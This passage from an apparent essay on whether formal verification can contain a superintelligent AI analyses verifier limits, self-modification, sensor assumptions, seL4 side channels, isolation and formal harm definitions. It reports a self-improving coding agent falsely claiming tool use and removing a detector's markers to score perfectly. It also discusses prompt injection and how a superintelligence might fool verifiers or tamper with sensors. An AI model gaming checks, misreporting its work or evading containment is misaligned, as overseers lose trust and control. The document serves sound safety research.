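| VGGNet16 | Classify images | 138 million | 150,000 |

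These figures show which problems researchers posed, and a tool may run out of time before it solves one. The problems about the largest networks were also limited, since the image generators have only five inputs that can vary and only 18 problems involved VGGNet16.

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a 2025 language model whose weights are public, has about a trillion parameters. This is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the largest network in the ViT set. Verification tools will improve, but frontier models are growing too, and verification time can rise much faster than network size.

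The properties are also very limited. A typical one is local robustness, which means that changing the pixels of one image, each by less than a set amount, never changes the network's answer. A verifier can prove this even if the answer is wrong, and the proof does not apply to any other image. For a language model, the natural requirement is that it never gives a harmful answer, but nobody knows how to write that as a constraint on numbers.

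A proof about one pass also covers only one token, whereas an agent may make millions of passes and read the results of its actions in between. Some tools can verify a network in such a loop. CORA, for example, can check whether a network that steers a car keeps a safe distance for a set length of time. But the networks checked this way are tiny compared with a language model, and CORA needs equations for how the car moves.

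Even for small networks, the guarantees are weaker than they look. Many verifiers model networks using exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run them. The competition's organisers therefore test a claimed counterexample by running the network in one fixed version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues admit that the verdict in very close cases can depend on numerical details. This dependence hardly matters for most engineering, but a superintelligence designing a network to deceive a verifier could deliberately create such cases.

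The verifiers may also have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI system. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. A good competition result is evidence that a verifier works, but it isn't a proof like the one for Keel. Operators would need much more assurance before using such a tool on a hostile machine.

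Builders can avoid many of these difficulties by verifying the ordinary code around the network instead. Suppose an agent can act only by sending commands to a small program that accepts ten listed commands and ignores everything else. An engineer can prove that no other command will get through. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it still holds if the network has a trillion parameters or if someone replaces it with a better one. But the proof covers only what the small program can recognise, and it does not show that the ten commands are harmless.

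### Machines that change themselves

A proof about a program may no longer apply once the program changes. An AI agent's developers, or the agent itself, can retrain its network or rewrite the code around it. The agent can also write notes and later read them as instructions. Text can change what a network computes without changing its parameters. Schuurmans and colleagues turned Gemini into a universal computer this way, with a prompt and a loop. A rule about self-modification therefore has to cover such notes as well as code.

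A related objection is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself, which would make it impossible to guarantee anything about the system. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) attribute this premise to Yampolskiy in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to extract the premises of arguments about AI from podcast interviews. Storing code externally is a problem for a verifier that inspects only the original files, but less of a problem if the verifier must check all code, wherever it was stored, before the machine can run it.

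Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification gives a more formal reason for pessimism. It concerns a rule, Φ, that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x), and states that no algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The theorem assumes three things about the rule and the definition of safety:

- What the next version computes depends only on what the current version computes, and not on how someone wrote it.
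- A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Having the same safety status as its next version is then a property of what a program computes. The program that never gives any output has this property, and the safe program whose next version is unsafe lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide which programs have it.

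Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and his example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and each new version answers only when the input is 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so if we know the current version is safe, we also know the next one won't be. The question is undecidable in this example only because we may not know whether the current version is safe.

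The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each current program only displays the text of some Turing machine T, and the rule replaces it with a program that, like HaltHarm, runs T and harms people if T stops. Every current program is obviously safe, but its replacement is safe exactly when T never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every T.

### Forbidding changes without a proof

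The usual reply is to restrict how the machine can change itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if the machine can make only a small, fixed set of changes, although he thinks this would reduce its ability to improve. A less restrictive approach lets the machine propose any change, but the change takes effect only if it comes with a valid proof that the new version is safe.

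This gives a guarantee that lasts however long the machine keeps changing. The first version is safe because the builders proved it safe, and every later version is safe because a checker accepted its proof. As Gumbau Mezquita objects, no general procedure ensures that the repeated checks will succeed, but a failed check only means that the machine misses an improvement.

He also points out that checking takes time. If the new version starts work before the checker has finished, an unverified machine is acting in the world. The operators could avoid this by using the old version, which they know to be safe, until the checker approves the new one, but he assumes that the machine would have to stop and wait.

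Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine of this general kind in 2003 and called it a Gödel machine. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, software, surroundings and goal. One part of the machine works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the part that searches, but only after proving that making the change now will achieve more of its goal than continuing to search.

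A Gödel machine's proofs are reliable only if its axioms correctly describe its surroundings. The proofs show that a change is useful for the stated goal, so the machine is safe only if the goal is. For containment, the builders would have to require proof that a change keeps a safety rule, instead of proof that it is useful.

### The difficulty of trusting a successor's proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a problem for machines that use proofs to approve their successors. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It now wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule:

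1. The machine must prove that everything its successor does will be safe.
2. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things that it has not. It knows only that the successor will prove in T that each action is safe before taking it.
3. It therefore has to prove that whenever T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, a machine that reasons in T can't prove this for every action unless T proves every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

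The machine could get round this by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, and eventually no weaker system would be left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked at several ways to avoid this loss but found none fully satisfactory.

The obstacle matters most if each machine has to decide for itself whether to trust the next. Operators can instead require every successor to submit its proofs to the same small checker, which no successor may alter. The machine then doesn't have to prove that T is reliable, but the operators have to believe that it is, just as mathematicians believe in the axioms they use. They also have to make sure that the checker has no bugs. If the machine proposed replacing the checker with one that used a stronger system, the operators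 would have to decide whether to trust that system, because the old checker couldn't prove it reliable.

A fixed checker does not make proofs easier to find. The proof may be manageable if the change is a new version of an ordinary program. But another round of training can alter billions of parameters at once, and the machine would then need a proof about a network far larger than any in the verification competition.

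### Replacing proofs with tests

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which drops Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof. They argued that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to a complex AI system will be improvements. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions, while the language model inside it stays the same. The system runs each new version on a set of programming tests and keeps working versions in an archive, from which it can develop later ones. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

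Zhang and colleagues ran the system in an isolated environment with time limits, and one of their experiments shows why this was sensible. The agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, so they asked it to reduce these false claims and scored it with software that looked for them. One version got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the markers the software relied on.

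Gumbau Mezquita proves that this kind of failure is always possible. Suppose the testers check inputs 0 to t at stage t. At each stage, the machine could answer correctly on every input up to t and wrongly on every later one, so it would pass all the tests and still be unsafe. He extends the result to any verifier that accepts a machine after seeing it behave correctly on a finite set of inputs.

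He also wrongly claims that every verifier that finishes its work must be of this kind. A verifier can read the program as well as observe what it does. The earlier proof about doubling whole numbers, for example, covers infinitely many inputs. His theorem is a strong argument against relying on tests when a machine may be trying to pass them, but it does not apply to a checker that demands proofs.

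Builders may be able to use both tests and proofs. Zhang and colleagues gave up on proving that a change makes the agent better at programming, which is a very broad claim. It is much easier to prove that a change does not alter the program that filters the agent's commands. A machine could use tests to find useful changes and still need a proof that each change follows a few narrow safety rules.

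## What does a proof cover when the input is the state of the world?

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a machine as beyond verification if its input is the state of the world. In practice, a machine receives only instrument readings, messages and files. These could defeat a verifier if there are too many possible inputs to list, if an input contains a program that the machine then runs, or if a false input makes the machine act on a wrong picture of its surroundings.

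The paper doesn't separate these difficulties, although they have different remedies. A large number of inputs rarely prevents a proof, and builders can usually decide whether a machine runs the programs it receives. False inputs are harder to handle, because nobody can show that an instrument works by reasoning about the program that reads it.

### Inputs too many to list

Suppose a controller fills a water tank. Every second it reads the level to the nearest centimetre, from 0 to 100, and it shuts the inlet valve whenever the reading is 90 or more. In an hour it takes 3,600 readings, which could form more than 10^7,200 different sequences. One proof covers them all, as with the program that doubles whole numbers, because the verifier only has to examine the instruction that compares each reading with 90.

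A larger input does not necessarily make a proof harder. Two lines are enough to prove that a program averaging the readings of a million thermometers will always report a temperature between the lowest and highest readings, apart from rounding.

The same is true of some much larger programs. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, proved that its C code does what its specification requires "and nothing more", in the project's words. A kernel has to handle whatever requests other programs make, in any order, and the developers didn't have to list them for the proof.

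Verification becomes difficult when the program responds to its input in a complicated way. The ACAS Xu networks take only five numbers as input, yet researchers needed a specialised tool to prove simple facts about them. A superintelligence might well be too hard to verify for the same reason, but not because the world is large.

### Inputs that contain programs

HaltHarm, the program in the impossibility proof, is hard to judge because it runs whatever Turing machine it receives. Under Assumption 2 of the paper, a superintelligence receives such inputs too. But a machine can receive a program without running it. Any Turing machine can be encoded as a whole number, and if the tank controller received that number, it would only compare it with 90.

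Programmers sometimes accidentally let a machine run its input as commands. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports an example in Verdi, a partly verified system that keeps identical copies of data on several computers. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not account for these characters in users' data, so it could mistake part of the data for further commands.

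One repair Fonseca and colleagues suggest is to send the length of each piece of data before the data itself. The server then reads exactly that many characters as data, whatever they are. An engineer could prove that this works for every possible message, including those that contain programs.

Separating data from instructions is harder in a language model, which receives both as one stream of tokens. A web page might contain a prompt injection, an instruction that someone has planted for an AI agent to obey. No known equivalent of the length marker reliably makes a model treat the page only as data.

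In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend placing limits outside the model instead. The surrounding software would give each agent only the permissions its current task requires. A planted instruction could still change what the agent tries to do, but the software would block anything outside those permissions. This helps less if the task requires a dangerous permission. For example, an agent that has to read private email and send replies already has the permissions it needs to leak a message.

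### Inputs that are false

A proof that the controller shuts the valve at a reading of 90 doesn't show how high the water can get. For that, we need some facts about the tank:

- The tank starts empty.
- The level rises by at most 2 cm a second while the valve is open, and doesn't rise while it is shut.
- Every reading is within 3 cm of the true level.
- The controller takes a reading before it first opens the valve and every second after that, and the valve shuts instantly.

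We can now prove that the level always stays below 95 cm:

1. If the controller leaves the valve open after a reading, that reading was below 90 cm. The true level was at most 3 cm higher, so it was below 93 cm.
2. The level rises by at most 2 cm before the next reading, so it remains below 95 cm.
3. If the next reading is 90 cm or more, the controller shuts the valve and the level stops rising. If the reading is lower, the true level is below 93 cm again, and the same argument covers the next second.

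The limit is the shut-off reading plus the sensor error plus the inflow between readings, or 90 + 3 + 2 = 95 cm. An engineer can use this sum to see how the limit would change if one of the facts did. If the valve took three seconds to close, another 6 cm of water could enter, raising the limit to 101 cm, and a tank one metre deep might overflow. Shutting the valve at a reading of 84 cm instead would bring the limit back to 95 cm.

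Now suppose the sensor sticks at 80 cm when the level is 80 cm, and water keeps entering at 2 cm a second. The controller keeps reading 80 and leaves the valve open. The sensor's error exceeds 3 cm after 1.5 seconds, the level reaches 95 cm after 7.5 seconds, and a tank one metre deep starts to overflow after 10 seconds. The controller follows its rule throughout. The theorem about the water level is still true, but it no longer applies to this tank because one of its assumptions is false.

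A second sensor would help. If the controller uses the higher of the two readings, the original proof still holds as long as at least one sensor reads no more than 3 cm too low. But a sensor stuck at a high value will shut the valve unnecessarily.

The controller could also detect a frozen sensor if we know that the water rises by at least 1 cm a second while the valve is open. Without that assumption, a constant reading might only mean that the water supply has stopped. With it, the level must rise by at least 7 cm in seven seconds. The errors in two readings can add up to at most 6 cm, so a working sensor must show a rise of at least 1 cm. If it shows no rise, the controller can shut the valve.

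This check may come too late to keep the level below 95 cm. If the sensor keeps repeating its last good reading, the true level could rise by 14 cm, from just below 93 cm, in the seven seconds after that reading. The new limit is 107 cm, so the engineers would need a deeper tank or a lower shut-off point. They would also rely on a new assumption about the minimum flow. And the check would miss a sensor that failed by reporting a slow, plausible rise.

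Ordinary sensors fail by accident, so engineers can estimate the risk. If each of two sensors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stuck at a given moment, and they fail independently, the chance that both are stuck is one in a million. This calculation wouldn't hold if a superintelligence wanted the tank to overflow and could tamper with the sensors, because it would probably tamper with both. A verifier would then have to show that the controller worked and that the machine couldn't tamper with the sensors.

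### What the seL4 proofs assume

Proofs about real software depend on similar assumptions. The kernel's developers list theirs in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They include:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (code written in the processor's own instructions) are correct on ARM processors, with a similar amount on other types.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
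- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Any device that can write to memory without going through the processor does not overwrite the kernel.

The proofs are still useful because the list lets a reviewer concentrate on a few small parts instead of many thousands of lines. The developers have reviewed the assembly and start-up code by hand, and they believe that proofs could eventually replace all of these assumptions. But they accept that some "assumptions about the physical world" will always remain. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, for example, the kernel may no longer behave as proved.

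The developers also know that one of their assumptions is false. Their confidentiality proof, which shows that secrets do not leak between programs, assumes the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing.

This gap became widely known in 2018, when researchers disclosed two groups of processor flaws called Meltdown and Spectre. CSIRO's *Crisis* explains that attackers can use both to read data without permission through side channels, which are routes not intended to carry information. CSIRO is the Australian research agency where the seL4 group then worked.

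One such channel is the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share its cache. When the first program uses its own memory, it may push the second program's data out of the cache. The second program then takes slightly longer to read that data, and can infer from the delay which parts of memory the first program used. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, so the kernel has enforced every rule in its specification.

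*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains why the proofs missed this. The standard interface between hardware and software defines what each instruction does but not how long it takes, and it leaves out features such as caches. The seL4 developers had added a defence against Meltdown by early 2018. But on the seL4 mailing list in 2020, Gernot Heiser, one of the group's researchers, called such measures workarounds for broken hardware and wrote that "verification has to assume sane behaviour of the hardware."

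Qian Ge, Heiser and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in *Time Protection* (2018). The kernel divides the larger caches so that each program has its own part. It clears the smaller ones whenever it switches programs, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program, so that the length of the switch carries no information. They tested this in seL4 and found that it closed timing channels with little slowdown, "within limitations of present hardware".

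Ge found that the Intel-compatible and ARM processors she tested had no instruction for clearing many of their internal stores, so the kernel couldn't close some of the timing channels. Sison says that a research processor his group developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features. The group is using it to try to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks.

The proof was still unfinished in September 2026. The group had originally planned to record every memory address that the kernel touches, but in the slides for *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counts more than 685 places where this broke existing proofs, besides those already repaired. Correcting one assumption about the hardware can therefore mean redoing a lot of work.

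Timing leaks are probably manageable. seL4's integrity proof, which shows that programs can't alter data without permission, does not depend on the assumption about hidden channels. A contained machine could use a cache to steal a password or pass messages to an accomplice, but only if it shared a processor with another program. Operators could avoid this particular leak by giving it a separate computer, though they would have to pay for the extra hardware.

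Assumptions can also fail where two pieces of software meet. Researchers verified the main loop of a library that runs on top of seL4 by assuming that the kernel's functions behave roughly as its manual describes. Sison points out that nobody had proved they do. The existing proofs relate the C code to a formal specification, but the manual is in English. One difficult case is a function that waits for a signal from another program, because the proof must allow for anything the kernel might do in the meantime. Sison reports that his group has nearly finished the proofs for a few such functions.

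### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified research systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates several computers that store copies of the same data. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The protocol that coordinates the computers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
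| The layer that connects verified code to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **8** | **4** | **16** |

The researchers found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the most intricate part of such systems, in more than eight months of searching. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

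Most of the bugs were in the connecting layer, where programmers had made false assumptions about the world outside the verified code. Chapar's servers relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message. Verdi's server relied on each user request arriving in one piece, and crashed when one didn't. Nine of the 11 bugs in this layer could make a server crash or hang.

One of Verdi's bugs closely resembles the stuck sensor. After a crash, the server tried to open a file containing a saved copy of its data. If the attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as a shortage of memory, the server treated the file as missing and answered users as if the saved operations had never happened. The verified code couldn't prevent this because it had received false information about the disk.

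Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from a verified program. When one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of working memory and crashed the server. The logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

The bugs in the specifications and tools weakened the guarantees without making the servers misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet's code to remove its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to require this protection, but anyone who assumed that it did would have trusted the proof too much.

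A bug in IronFleet's tools was more alarming. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, another tool missed the error message and reported that verification had succeeded, even for a program containing a plainly false statement. The simple fix was to make the tool check for a crash before checking for a report of success.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that a fault in verified code can survive only if the verifier or the specification has a matching fault. An accidental failure is therefore unlikely, because two separate mistakes have to coincide. But a superintelligence that wrote the code could create the match deliberately.

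The results also show where testing is most useful. The bugs were concentrated in parts that typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, and the testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They studied only three research prototypes, so we can't infer how many bugs a verified containment system would have. But its builders would do well to test the code around the verified part as carefully as they verify that part.

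### Verifying isolation for AI systems

These assumptions matter in practice to AI developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

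OpenAI responded in part by pausing reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring.

Gekker and colleagues argue for adding formal verification to such defences. They interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society and held a workshop to rank priorities for AI security. The participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. These properties include keeping an agent within approved systems, isolating sensitive processes, controlling what each process can read or write, and limiting how much data can leave.

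Gekker and colleagues argue that AI agents will be too fast and numerous for people to watch more than a small share of what they do, so some rules have to hold without supervision. They also expect AI coding tools to make proofs easier to produce. Some contributors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, as the agenda discloses, and one of these companies develops monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND, the research institute that employs several other contributors, had independent reviewers check the work. The technical argument seems sound regardless of these interests, and Gekker and colleagues accept that verification "cannot eliminate all risks".

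Isolation suits verification because most of the relevant facts are inside the computer. For example, a program can limit how much data an AI system sends out each day by keeping a running total of message sizes and blocking any message that would take the total over the limit. The proof resembles the one for the tank, but this program doesn't need a sensor because it handles every message itself and can count the bytes exactly.

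Such a limit could make it much harder to steal a model. If a model's parameters take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, sending them all out would take 1,000 days. The limit would do little to stop the machine from sending a short harmful message, because the program counts the data but doesn't check what it means. Verifying that an action will do no harm outside the computer is a much larger task.

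The proof also depends on all the data passing through the program. It would give no protection if someone had left a second network connection open. A correct isolation program can't prevent this kind of misconfiguration unless the proof also covers how operators set the program up.

Gekker and colleagues suggest a partial solution. Operators would write down which connections they want, for example that agent A may communicate with agent B but not with agent C, and a verifier would check that the actual network settings produce exactly those connections. This would catch a setting that contradicts the written policy, but not a policy that permits the wrong connection or a cable missing from the verifier's description of the network.

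Someone therefore has to gather evidence for whatever the proof assumes. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases that cover containment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case for an isolated AI system could include a proof about the program that limits its messages, an inspection of the cables, and the results of attempts to get data out by other routes. If the operators moved the system to another building, they would have to repeat the inspection, even though the proof would still hold.

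They could also keep testing the assumptions while the machine runs. For example, a separate device could try to send a harmless message out of the isolated network once a minute, and cut the machine's power if the message arrived. If an unwanted connection that could carry one megabyte a second opened just after a test, about 60 megabytes might escape before the next one. The test would detect only the routes that its designers had thought to try, and a superintelligence might find others.

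## Can anyone prove that an action will do no harm in the world?

A program can count exactly how many bytes leave a computer, but many actions cause harm later and somewhere else. A message may persuade someone to do something dangerous, and a drug may poison a patient days after a machine prescribed it. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by treating harm as one labelled operation, HarmHumans. A proof that a real action is harmless would need a definition of harm, a model of the world that covers the effects the action could have, and a derivation showing that those effects stay within acceptable bounds.

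Computers can check the steps of a proof mechanically. But people have to supply the definition of harm and the model of the world from their own knowledge, and a mistake in either can make a valid proof worthless. Melo and colleagues, whose exact method relies on a function that recognises acceptable outputs, say that defining this function is the main difficulty in practice.

### A formal definition of harm

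Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. If U measures how well off the person is, the harm is

max(0, U after the default action − U after the actual action).

The harm is zero if the person would have been no better off under the default. Before acting, an agent can calculate the expected harm by averaging the harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

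Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, we would expect:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive only because of the treatment | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die only because of the treatment | – | 0 | 10 |

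Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, but 10 of those would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. An agent that cared only about the survival rate would have no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for harm from each action's score. If the penalty equals the expected harm, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

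Counting deaths alone cannot measure this kind of harm, because no patient both receives the treatment and goes without it. The figure of 10 deaths assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who wouldn't. The harm would be 0 if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only those who would have recovered. The survival rates would be the same in all these cases, so a trial that recorded only survival could show only that the harm lies between 0 and 0.2. It would give the same range for treatment 1. To tell the treatments apart, a verifier needs a causal model of how they work.

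The result also depends on the default action that the treatment is compared with. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment. But if the default is treatment 2, and surviving on one treatment is independent of surviving on the other, 16 patients in 100 would die on treatment 1 and survive on treatment 2, an expected harm of 0.16. Doing nothing can be a bad default for a machine that people already depend on. If the machine controls a hospital's ventilators, doing nothing could be lethal, and almost any other action would look harmless by comparison.

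Simple comparisons also give odd results when something else was about to cause the same damage. If a machine cuts off a town's water just before a flood would have done so, the residents may be no worse off than if the machine had not acted. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead require that the action caused the bad outcome. For a given alternative action, their definition agrees with the simple comparison whenever the alternative would have left the person better or worse off, but harm is still possible under it when the person would have been equally badly off. Richens and colleagues handle difficult cases with a more complicated version of their own definition.

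Operators can prove something useful without first defining harm in general. They can choose a narrower rule, such as a maximum level of a drug in a patient's blood, and prove that an action follows it, though the proof won't cover other kinds of harm.

### Replacing a simulation with a bound

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the checker must not hurt anyone while it works. They infer that it has to simulate the program and predict the consequences "in an isolated situation", with no effect on the outside world. If the program sends an email and acts on the reply, the simulation would need to include the person who replies. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements would soon make an exact prediction wrong.

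A checker only has to show that every possible outcome is acceptable, and it can do this without predicting which one will happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends world models that err on the side of caution where feasible. Such a model must allow for everything that could really happen, and may also allow for things that couldn't.

Suppose an AI system decides when a pump gives a patient a drug. The pump gives at most one dose of 100 mg a day and ignores any further requests. The drug spreads evenly through at least 40 litres of body fluid, so each dose raises its level by at most 2.5 mg per litre. The level must never exceed 10 mg per litre. An exact prediction would need a detailed model of the patient's liver and kidneys, but a bound needs only the smallest share of the drug that the body could remove in a day:

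| Share removed each day | Highest level the model allows if daily doses continue | Daily doses the checker can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, perhaps none | No limit | 4 |
| At least 20% | Just under 12.5 mg per litre | 7 |
| At least 25% | Just under 10 mg per litre | Any number |
| At least 50% | Just under 5 mg per litre | Any number |

The proof for 25% is short. If the level after one dose is at most 10 mg per litre, it falls to at most 7.5 before the next dose, because the body removes at least a quarter of the drug in between. The next dose adds at most 2.5, so the level is again at most 10. The same argument applies to every later day.

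This proof doesn't mention the AI system's program. The system could run any Turing machine, and the level would still stay within the limit as long as the pump worked and the assumptions about the patient were true. A proof therefore doesn't always require a simulation, because limiting what the machine can do allows a proof to cover every program it might run.

However, the checker rejects some safe treatment. If a patient's body removes half the drug each day, daily doses are safe indefinitely, but a checker without information about removal has to stop approving them after four. With better information about the patient, it could approve more. The rule also covers only overdoses, so the AI system could still hurt the patient by withholding the drug.

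### When a bound is too loose

Bounds can also cover people's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could specify a set of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe whichever of these things people do.

For a driverless car, the model might represent pedestrians as able to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2 seconds and covers 10 metres. A pedestrian can move at most 6 metres in that time. If the car brakes immediately, it can't hit anyone more than 16 metres away, and the proof doesn't have to predict what pedestrians will do. On a crowded street, however, someone will nearly always be closer than that. At 2 metres per second the safe distance falls to 1.6 metres, so the car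 could still move, but only at walking pace. If people stood close enough on every side, it couldn't move at all. Human drivers go faster because they expect most pedestrians not to run into the road.

The method works much less well for messages. If the model allows people to respond to a message in any way they physically could, the verifier can't approve even a weather forecast, or silence, because someone might respond to either with violence.

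If the verifier compared the worst outcome of sending the message with the worst outcome of doing nothing, it would make the opposite error. In this model, people might do terrible things even if they receive no message, so sending one never makes the worst case worse. The verifier would approve instructions for building a bomb as readily as the forecast. To tell these messages apart, it needs a model of how each one changes what people are likely to do.

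Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They also discuss a rule forbidding a chatbot to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

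A bound is most useful when physical limits, such as the size of a dose or the speed of a car, keep the possible consequences small. It helps least when the consequences depend on what people decide to do, which is a serious limitation for containment because a superintelligence might do most of its damage by persuading people.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base AI safety on such proofs. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that building AI from components with proven safety properties is the only way to keep a very capable system under control. One of their proposals is the provable contract, in which secure hardware allows a physical action only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal rule.

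Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, say the proposal covers hardware because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of computer chips. Engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts. For example, a sensor could erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it, and an AI chip could stop working after a fixed time or outside a permitted area.

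The 2024 paper groups this and several related proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it will always follow a rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it will break one. The guarantee depends on a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because the verifier may be able to check its outputs instead.

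Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the rule must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: no specification | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
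| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests that also examine the system's internal states | 10: a proof that people can read and check for themselves |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier runs tests and can calculate how much it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is certain to be correct if the world model is correct. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof too long for anyone to read.

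Aiming for the highest level of every component would be a mistake. A rule about outputs alone, such as "never request more than one dose a day", can hold in every possible world, but a rule about consequences can't, because in some worlds even a harmless-looking action kills someone. Level 7 for specifications also seems out of reach, because people disagree about what they want. The most plausible systems would probably combine a strong verifier with a limited rule and a well-understood setting.

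Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that obeys the rule in the model should also obey it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second. The guaranteed minimum probability is 99.6% after an hour, 92% after a day and 7.5% after 30 days.

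For longer use, they suggest approving a system for a limited period and requiring a new check before it continues. A monitor could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two differed. The backup is necessary because switching off some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, would be dangerous.

The formula is less reassuring when applied to a superintelligence. An estimate of ε would normally come from experience with ordinary plans, but a search for plans that pass the check may favour those that pass only because the model is wrong, just as a search for programs can favour harmful ones that a short test misses.

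For complicated settings, developers would probably need machine learning to produce the world model. Yu (2026) warns in the review *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't show that such a model is safe. Errors can enter at any stage, from the original observations to later updates, and lead to unsafe decisions. A flood model that is right on 999 days out of 1,000 is useless if it fails on the day of the flood.

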